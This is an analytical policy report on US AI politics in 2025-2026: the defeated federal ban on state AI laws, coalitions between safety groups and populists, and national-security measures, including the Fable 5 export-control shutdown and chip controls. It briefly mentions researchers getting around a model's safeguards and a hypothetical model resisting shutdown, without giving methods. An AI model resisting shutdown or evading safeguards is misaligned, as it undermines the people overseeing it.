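| Child safety | Blackburn, family groups | Exemptions that worked |
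| Distrust of technology companies | Bannon, Davis | Probably no exemption the companies could accept |
| Catastrophic risk | AI safety groups | An exemption for frontier laws, or strong federal ones |

States' rights mattered most to people whose states already had AI laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator from Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed AI protections for children and wouldn't meet again for two years. Tennessee had the first state law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices.

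Family groups feared that the ban would reach beyond what most people think of as AI. The ban also covered "automated decision systems", and WORLD's *A fundamental split among Trump supporters* reports that critics thought courts might apply this phrase to the age checks that about two dozen states required on pornography sites.

Many conservatives already distrusted the companies because they believed social media firms had suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections. Thierer, whose idea had just lost, told AP that hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor". Davis considered a compromise with the companies worse than the original ban.

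Catastrophic risk was the least visible of the four. Greene wrote that she wouldn't vote for "the development of skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, but her post was mainly about states' rights. Mowshowitz, whose main worry is catastrophe, found that hardly anyone had raised it aloud. He suspects it still had a large influence in the background, though he offers no direct evidence.

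Blackburn accepted a five-year ban that would have covered frontier safety laws, believing that it exempted laws protecting children and artists. She withdrew her support when she learned that the exemptions were weak. Transformer infers that a ban limited to laws like SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier bill, would have passed. This is a guess, since no such vote was held, but it fits Blackburn's conduct, which is the best evidence available.

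### Whether safety groups built the alliance

People on each side of the alliance tend to credit their own side. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, says in MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that it helped to organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators. It also arranged a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. Obsolete credits Demand Progress, a technology policy group, with organising over 140 groups. WORLD emphasises family groups, while Republican aides and conservative lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were solely responsible. Blackburn's spokeswoman disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to abandon the deal.

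Jason Van Beek's account is stronger evidence because it credits others. He had worked for Thune before becoming a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that opposed the ban. After the vote, he said that events had gone basically as Davis and Bannon described. He may have wanted to please allies he would need again, but he had an obvious incentive to claim more credit for his own organisation.

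The safety groups seem to have organised part of the alliance and joined a conservative revolt that had its own causes. LawAI's analysis was probably their most important contribution. It appeared before Davis and Bannon began their Monday campaign and addressed the exact point on which Blackburn's support for the compromise depended. According to Transformer, she might not have changed her mind without LawAI, ARI and Encode, another safety group.

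These groups mostly raised other people's concerns. Encode joined Common Sense Media and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation in signing a letter about children's safety. After the vote, ARI's president, Brad Carson, listed threats to children's safety, artists and consumers. He also argued that the ban had failed because it threatened so many laws at once; Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200. Much of the alliance's breadth therefore came from how much the ban's supporters had asked for, which gave very different people something to lose.

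The alliance's breadth on the right probably mattered most. Democrats were likely to oppose anything in Trump's budget bill, so left-wing groups mainly had to keep them united. The four deciding votes had to come from Republicans, who were more likely to listen to governors, churches and *War Room* than to the Teamsters. Building support across the right is a narrower achievement than uniting left and right, but safety groups could hardly have managed it alone.

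### Attempts since July 2025

In November 2025 Republicans tried again to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump backed the attempt, but Republican governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed it (Bloomberg Government, *Republican governors criticize Trump push to ban state AI rules*). House members led by Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, also wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. Congress left the ban out of the bill. Unlike the budget bill, a defence bill can be filibustered, so this time Republicans also needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate.

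Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money, much as Cruz had tried to. The order didn't cancel any state law. As Baker Botts explains in *Inside the DOJ's new AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must refer a law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must agree to block it.

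The White House could still put pressure on individual states. In February 2026 it told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, despite its provisions on protecting children from chatbots. The dispute didn't obviously hurt Fiefia, who won a primary for the state Senate in June with 69.5% of the vote.

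In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's law was the only state law named in the December order. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker, notice-based law. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but some were trying to amend and delay the law before xAI sued.

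On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Within days conservative groups, including the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, launched a new coalition for tougher rules. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reports that the coalition planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. This gave part of the 2025 alliance its own organisation and funding. The framework has not produced a law.

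Obernolte returned in June with a Democratic partner, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and a draft bill to preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower, and Trahan is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's original act.

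Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, as of the end of November 2026, none of the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws had been a statute. The Justice Department's task force had not yet won a court ruling. States kept legislating, and Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a Washington panel on 1 December, Fiefia and Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

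### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Senate rules make it easier to block a measure than to pass one. The numbers below assume that all 47 Democrats in the 2025 Senate took the same side and that every senator voted.

| Aim in the 2025 Senate | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ban from the budget bill | 51 | 4 |
| Filibuster a ban in an ordinary bill | 41 | 0 |
| Pass a federal AI safety law over a filibuster | 60 | 13 |
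| Override a presidential veto of that law | 67 | 20 |

Allies who want to block a proposal also need only to dislike it, whereas allies who want to enact a law have to find one text that each of them prefers to the status quo, and such a text may not exist.

The Republicans who opposed the ban disagreed about how much AI regulation should be left to the states. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed protections of its own, not to federal preemption itself, according to her statement quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by January 2026 she was promoting a single federal rulebook for AI. Greene wanted states to keep the right to regulate AI "and anything else". Fiefia would let the federal government deal with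 catastrophic risks that cross state lines but leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. All three could oppose the ban in 2025, but a bill creating Blackburn's federal rulebook would take away the state authority that Greene was defending.

Mowshowitz similarly argues that opponents of a bad bill can honestly point to any of its faults, including ones that aren't their main concern. Safety groups could talk about children in 2025 because the ban threatened child-safety laws. Supporters of a good bill, he argues, have to say what it is mainly for, though they can offer other people reasons to back it.

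A reader of his post drew the opposite lesson, that sponsors should build a giant coalition by adding whatever other groups care about. That might well bring in votes, but negotiators who need to cut something will probably start with the clauses that have the fewest defenders. The deal between Blackburn and Cruz exempted laws on children and artists but left frontier safety laws under the ban.

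## Campaigning with populists of the right and left

Safety groups did not start the conservative revolt against the ban on state AI laws, but in 2026 they began organising populists on the left and right. They asked these populists to support restrictions on AI rather than just oppose a bill.

### The New Orleans meeting and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of the safety groups that had opposed the ban, did much of this organising. It is funded by an endowment that the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave in 2021, and says it takes no donations from AI companies.

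In January 2026 FLI invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives, while the hosts hoped their guests would not fight.

On 4 March FLI published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. The strictest would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Others call for off-switches, independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Several have little to do with catastrophe, such as those that call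 for labels on AI-generated content and a ban on chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment.

By early December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. They include Bannon, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies as supporters. FLI had meanwhile started an advertising campaign in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million.

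People can sign a principle without agreeing on what it requires. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed the Declaration, yet Transformer reported around the start of April that he was now focused on achieving "superintelligence", which he defined by the value models deliver to businesses. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, supported "the spirit" of the principles and added eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights. The principles don't mention China, treaties, state laws or data centres, and FLI would probably have collected far fewer signatures if they had.

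Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. The newspaper added that these allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

### How Humans First lost its left wing

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and lobbying group, tried to bring left and right together in one organisation. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the idea to talks in 2025 between the heads of CAIS and Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room*. Allen doubted that AI would bring collective ruin, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to start a social movement.

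In January 2026, two CAIS staff members incorporated what became Humans First. It had a left-wing coalition led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, and a right-wing one led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

The two sides' priorities soon clashed. At a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church that March, nearly everyone raised a hand when the speakers asked who was worried about mass surveillance, Spitfire News reported. But Humans First was also campaigning for a Florida bill that would have required children to get a parent's permission before opening an account with a chatbot companion. Opponents of online age checks disliked the bill because a company can't tell which users are children without checking adults' ages too.

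A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as its chair. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she calls the joint version a great idea in theory, but says the left and the right talk and work too differently. Transformer suggests that attacks from technology investors and their allies also played a significant role in the change, since Trump tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left the group.

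The attacks were largely about money. CAIS had given Humans First a loan. Kremer had not repaid it by the summer and declined to reveal its size. By early 2024 CAIS had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and is also Transformer's largest funder. Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz.

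### What the May letter can take credit for

In mid-May Humans First, a new conservative group, sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his allies. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, and compared this to aircraft certification. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* counts about three dozen church leaders among the signatories. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, others included Bannon, Geoffrey Miller and two people from AI safety groups: Jason Van Beek of FLI and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, had recommended Kremer to CAIS.

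On 2 June, within three weeks of the letter, Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The White House didn't grant the letter's main demand, mandatory approval. In September the campaign group ARI (2026) was still asking the administration to make the framework public.

The White House had also begun to act before the letter arrived. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) mentions that Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was weighing several options, and that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

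Inside the administration, David Sacks had stepped back from his White House role in March. The Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) cites reports from earlier in May that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were pushing for guardrails. Outside the administration, ARI (2026) was arguing to the White House that month for reviewing models before release.

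The order came no closer to mandatory approval than the options already under discussion, which suggests that the letter didn't change Trump's mind. The letter may have helped Wiles and Bessent by showing that some of Trump's most loyal supporters favoured testing, but there is no direct evidence of this. Transformer notes that the administration later put export controls on models it considered dangerous. These controls were compulsory, as the signatories wanted, but fell far short of a general approval system, and officials worried about hacking had their own reasons for supporting them.

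### What Sanders and Bannon each want

On 15 September FLI brought left and right together again at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to Scripps News, the speakers included Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, the Texas Republican Chip Roy, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other.

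Sanders announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until safety rules are in place. He also wanted Trump to negotiate a pause with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Bannon didn't want to wait for Congress and called for executive action. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from China before turning to domestic rules.

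| Question | Sanders | Bannon | How the demands fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company power | Curb the "AI oligarchs" | Stop being "supplicants to the oligarchs" | Agree |
| Frontier models | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Require testing and government approval | Differ in strictness |
| Who acts | Congress, by statute | Trump, by executive action | Differ, but both could happen |
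| China | Negotiate a joint pause | Cut off chips and technology | Conflict |

The disagreement over who acts matters because a future president could revoke an order by Trump as easily as Trump revoked Joe Biden's. Bannon's approach is also in tension with the Declaration he signed, which says that major decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support rather than government decree.

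Sanders and Bannon partly agree on China, because Sanders accepts export controls. His data-centre bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable AI laws. China could regain access to the chips by regulating AI, so the ban could serve as leverage for a treaty. Bannon wants to cut China off unconditionally, which would leave American negotiators with little to offer.

They also distrust the companies in ways that could divide them over a specific bill. Bannon accused companies that ask for safety rules of trying to create "a moat, a cartel". The government approval that he and the other signatories demanded in May could easily shield the largest companies from competition, since they can best afford the process.

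### How allies change the agenda

The data-centre bill that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 shows that the weaker members of an alliance may not get to set its priorities. Safety advocates had helped to interest Sanders in the risk of human extinction from AI, but the bill would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed laws that made AI "safe and effective", shared out its economic gains and kept it from raising electricity prices.

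Transformer criticised the bill for leaving "safe" and "effective" undefined and for omitting any route to an international treaty. A construction ban would also leave existing data centres running, so companies could keep training models in them. The bill therefore does more for people who don't want a data centre nearby than for people who fear the models being trained.

This is likely to keep happening because, as Anton Leicht points out in *Press Play To Continue*, campaigners on jobs, inequality and the environment have bigger lobbies and more voters behind them than campaigners on catastrophic risk. So the export ban and any limits on how companies use models internally would probably be among the first clauses to be dropped.

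Leicht thinks half of the package could be worse than none. If the United States paused alone, computing power, money and researchers would gradually move to countries where American voters have no say. He also thinks one large country that stays out could undo a pause. Emissions cuts are different because each one helps a little, so an environmentalist can usually accept half of the cuts she wanted.

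Humans First has also changed its emphasis. In July it held a national day of protest against data centres, and Transformer met more than 30 people at the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Hardly any knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, learned that day about Kremer's part in the 6 January rally, and said she was focused on stopping the data centre.

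But the organisation had asked for government approval of frontier models two months earlier, and Kremer was still making the case for AI safety to members of Congress in July. Data centres may simply be her way of recruiting people. The difficulty will come if she asks those recruits to campaign for model testing after the local council has rejected the data centre.

In March FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had told Florida's agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This is a concrete and useful result of FLI's work with Republicans, but it has little to do with superintelligence.

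Some safety advocates and left-wing populists have opposed each other in elections. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a North Carolina primary in which Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by ARI's president, Brad Carson, supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed frontier AI bill SB 1047, ran for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

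### The case against building a movement

Leicht had predicted some of this drift in September 2025. Besides the risk of association with cranks, Leicht saw a mismatch between popular movements and safety policy. Useful rules change as the technology does, but people who join a movement for a specific demand often see a change of plan as betrayal. A movement formed around a limit on the computation used in training, for example, would have been defending an unworkable rule by the time Leicht wrote.

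Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their supporters, because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. AI safety campaigners have no comparable way to show whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so Leicht expected their movement to drift towards complaints that are easier to explain.

He also thought that organised support would devalue spontaneous support. A politician takes a protest of 5,000 people as a sign of what many other voters think, and it is a much weaker sign if a foundation paid to assemble the crowd. Leicht believed that the ban on state laws fell partly because the opposition looked genuine. He preferred small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which began as a youth organisation.

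Leicht gave a similar warning about political opportunism in May 2025. He argued that a party believes converts only if they have given something up by converting, usually the other party's trust. He also thought that few groups working on frontier AI had anyone whom Republicans already trusted.

Humans First avoided that last problem by recruiting people like Kremer, whose loyalty to Trump is hard to question. This drew a different accusation from the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" group, which claimed that effective altruists hire Republicans to give themselves "cover" while Democrats make up most of the staff and donors.

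In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht added that ideas popular at both edges of Congress rarely become law. Sanders and Josh Hawley had previously agreed on capping credit-card interest, with little result. Moderates can also easily look friendly to growth by attacking a populist bill. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data-centre bill within hours, using the words "idiocy" and "China First".

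### The replies, and what has happened since

People who favour a broader movement answer that working quietly with those in power had already failed. SB 1047 was a fairly moderate bill, but the largest companies still fought it and California's governor vetoed it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way the field can get what it wants. Shakeel Hashim, who called safety the junior partner in the anti-AI coalition, still doesn't reject the coalition. He thinks betting on strong technocratic rules in the current climate is "optimistic, if not naive".

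A reader of Hashim's article argued that the junior partner can improve its position by earning trust. The reader wrote that Sanders is believable on extinction because he also takes up environmental complaints that many safety advocates consider unimportant. Safety advocates could likewise support some of the populists' demands and ask for help in return. The reader also thought that campaign money was destroying this trust, and that well-informed progressives would stay suspicious of Anthropic because it had helped defeat Allam.

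Others argue that bipartisan advocacy does little harm, since safety policy suffered mainly from depending on one party. Biden's order needed no Republican support, so Republicans could easily treat it as his project. Advocates could avoid this by requiring sponsors from both parties before endorsing a measure. This is a good argument for bipartisan bills, but left-wing and right-wing activists can support the same bill without sharing an organisation. Humans First tried to bring them into one organisation and gave up after about two months.

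Leicht predicted accusations of astroturfing (passing off a funded campaign as a spontaneous one), and later events have supported this. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement. One Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that the group's protest photographs were AI-generated.

But he expected the suspicion to spread to all public support for AI rules, and there is little sign of that. Transformer found the criticism mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington. Blackburn and Roy spoke at FLI's assembly anyway. Politicians could not plausibly attribute the concern about AI and data centres in November's exit poll to a loan from CAIS.

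Democrats haven't rejected frontier safety as a Republican cause, as Leicht feared they might. Sanders and Casar want stricter rules than most Republicans do. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, Carson and Steinhauser were among those who signed a joint letter, published by ARI (2026), that asked the Trump administration to investigate with help from independent auditors, so the signatories only had to agree that someone should find out what had happened.

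By early December Congress had passed neither the data-centre moratorium nor a ban on superintelligence. This fits Leicht's view of populist alliances, but Congress hadn't passed a more moderate frontier safety law either. His preferred approach, which begins with transparency and incident reporting, has done better in the states. California passed a law on both before the New Orleans alliance formed.

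Another part of Leicht's advice is now out of date. In April 2026 he still hoped that companies and safety advocates could keep frontier safety out of public attention long enough to reach a compromise, though he admitted that delaying the public's say troubled him. The Hugging Face incident and an election in which AI mattered to so many voters have since made it impossible to keep the issue quiet.

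His advice for issues that are already prominent was to work out a good version of a policy before politicians need one. The Declaration gives a senator very little to put into a bill. ARI's submission to the White House in May offered more. It listed capabilities the government should consider reviewing, including manipulation and autonomous AI research, and proposed that CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, should contribute its technical expertise until Congress creates a dedicated agency.

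## Working through national-security officials

ARI wanted CAISI, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, to supply the expertise for reviewing frontier models. On 2 June 2026 Trump gave the main decision, which models count as powerful enough to review, to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. No alliance of campaigners had got the federal government to act so forcefully on a frontier model. But officials targeted the laboratory friendliest to AI safety laws, and they acted in secret under unpublished criteria.

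### What security agencies can offer

Most proposals for frontier AI safety need a new law, and many need a new agency. Security officials already have legal powers, large budgets and security clearances, and many sceptics trust them. A Republican senator who sees AI safety as a Biden-era cause may still want to know what the NSA thinks a model can do.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed case for working through national-security officials shortly before Trump returned to office. It argued that the government should be able to judge the worst risks itself, since companies should not "grade their own homework". Some of this assessment needs classified data or information from law enforcement, so a university or a safety group couldn't do it alone.

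Their essay was also easy for a sceptic to accept. It takes no position on whether AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks is close or dangerous, and it starts with what hostile governments might do with advanced models. But it also lists losing control of a highly capable model among the threats the government should assess. An official who cared only about Chinese hackers could therefore support the whole programme, including tests for loss of control.

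| Subject | What safety advocates usually want | What security officials usually want |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biological testing | To find dangerous abilities before release | The same, plus early use of those abilities for defence |
| Model weights | To stop thieves from running a model without its safeguards | To keep American technology from China |
| Chip exports | To slow rivals and make the race less urgent | To deny China computing power for its military |
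| Military use | Limits, especially on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Freedom to decide for themselves |
| Racing China | Room to slow down if a model looks unsafe | To stay ahead |
| Publication | Results that outsiders can check | Secrecy about methods and often about findings |

The two groups agree most closely on weights, the numbers produced by training a model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and, as Zelikow and colleagues point out, remove its safeguards. The publication of test results gets less attention than military use but affects every test. If officials keep the results secret, outside scientists can't find mistakes in them and legislators can't use them to argue for a law.

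### From a safety institute to the NSA

In October 2024 President Biden made the US AI Safety Institute a hub for security testing that could do classified work with the security agencies. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still do the testing that security officials cared about, under voluntary agreements, but it would concentrate on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and threats from foreign AI systems. Lutnick also wanted it to resist foreign rules that he considered burdensome for American companies.

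In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House reacted quickly, and by early May its staff had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to examine new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. People at the companies told Axios that they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures.

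Just Security, a website on law and policy, reports that Trump pulled an executive order on AI in May, hours before the signing ceremony, because of concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

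Trump settled on up to 30 days of early government access to models in the order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The security agencies develop a classified benchmark for measuring a model's hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government early access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

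A developer can also refuse. The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement, and Just Security points out that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus, or that resisted being shut down, would not become a covered frontier model for either reason. The programme is much narrower than the one Zelikow and colleagues had proposed.

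### The nineteen-day shutdown

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as its restricted Mythos 5 model but more safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* mentions reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

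Officials acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. A White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, described the controls as a last resort and claimed that the administration had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the risk was serious, saying the company had seen the technique find a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter.

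The legal basis was also shaky. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export-control law as the most likely authority. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often done this for chip shipments to particular Chinese customers, but never on this scale. A Harvard Law Review essay describes the export rules as a strained fit for a model that people use online. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but Trump's officials withdrew it in May 2025.

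The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. Bove (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Trump's order had left such early access optional, but the administration had now obtained it from one company.

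The effect went beyond Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could now regard the framework as voluntary, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours faster technological progress, also calls the arrangement involuntary licensing.

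### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials had already used security powers against Anthropic that year when the Commerce Department issued its directive. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The resulting litigation was still under way in July.

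Other parts of the government didn't treat Anthropic as a threat. The Commerce Department had an agreement to test its models before release, and by May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use them despite the Pentagon's designation. Advocates who speak of winning over "the national-security community" are dealing with departments that may disagree, and Anthropic's good relationship with one didn't protect it from another.

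Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but officials shut Fable down anyway. Just Security mentions speculation that they singled out the company because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that they were genuinely worried about hacking. But they only asked OpenAI, whereas they ordered Anthropic. They never published the order, so outsiders can't tell how much of this difference was due to the dispute.

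### What is binding

Few of the administration's measures place lasting duties on developers of frontier models.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the June order | Nobody | Any president |
| Cybersecurity directives under the same order | Civilian federal agencies | The government |
| Commerce's directive of 12 June | Anthropic, for under three weeks | Commerce, which lifted it |
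| Anthropic's promises of 30 June | Anthropic, on terms negotiated in private | Unclear |
| Commerce's November rule on overseas data centres | Companies that rent out restricted chips | Commerce |
| Chip controls in the defence bill | Chip and equipment makers, if Trump signs it | Congress |

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Without knowing the criteria for passing, developers can't easily prepare for a review, and Congress can't easily tell whether officials are applying the criteria fairly.

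On 4 October Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities after consulting companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

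Two of the four come from intelligence and defence, so the task force will probably consider security concerns. But Trump told it to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, and its report will not be binding. The administration also asked for this advice only a few days after endorsing self-policing in the White House Accord.

### Whether arguments or capabilities moved officials

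The timing suggests that Mythos did more than any argument to change the administration's mind. Trump had opposed new rules for more than a year while advocates warned officials about dangerous models. Within about a month of the Mythos announcement, White House staff were discussing government reviews with the companies.

The content of the June order also suggests that officials had not accepted the general case for AI safety. Safety advocates had warned about biological weapons and loss of control for years, but the order's benchmark measures only what Mythos had just demonstrated. Officials persuaded by that case would probably have included at least the biological risks, which were already part of CAISI's job.

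Arguments mattered more once the White House had decided to act. While Wiles and Bessent were reportedly pressing for guardrails, people worried about China persuaded Trump to pull the first draft. They could not stop him from addressing the subject, but the version he eventually signed allowed a third as much time for reviews as the first draft and included the clause against licensing.

The shutdown in June also began with a demonstration, which most of the specialists who commented publicly thought proved little. Officials who react to what they have just seen may therefore act on vivid but weak evidence and ignore a serious danger that nobody can show them. Nobody can safely demonstrate an engineered pandemic the way a hacker can demonstrate a cyberattack on a test computer, so advocates who worry most about biology can't count on a moment like Mythos.

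### Chip controls: one phone call and one scandal

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and some security hawks and safety advocates support export controls on those chips. The controls are a useful test of the alliance because some of the same legislators tried to tighten them in two successive defence bills.

The first attempt was the GAIN AI Act, by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. It would have required companies to offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it in October 2025 but that negotiators later removed it from the defence bill amid White House opposition. Banks has since said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

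That December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25% of the revenue. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports that Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had been working on tighter controls and thought Trump agreed with them. Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telephoned the president, and the White House sent word to allow the sales.

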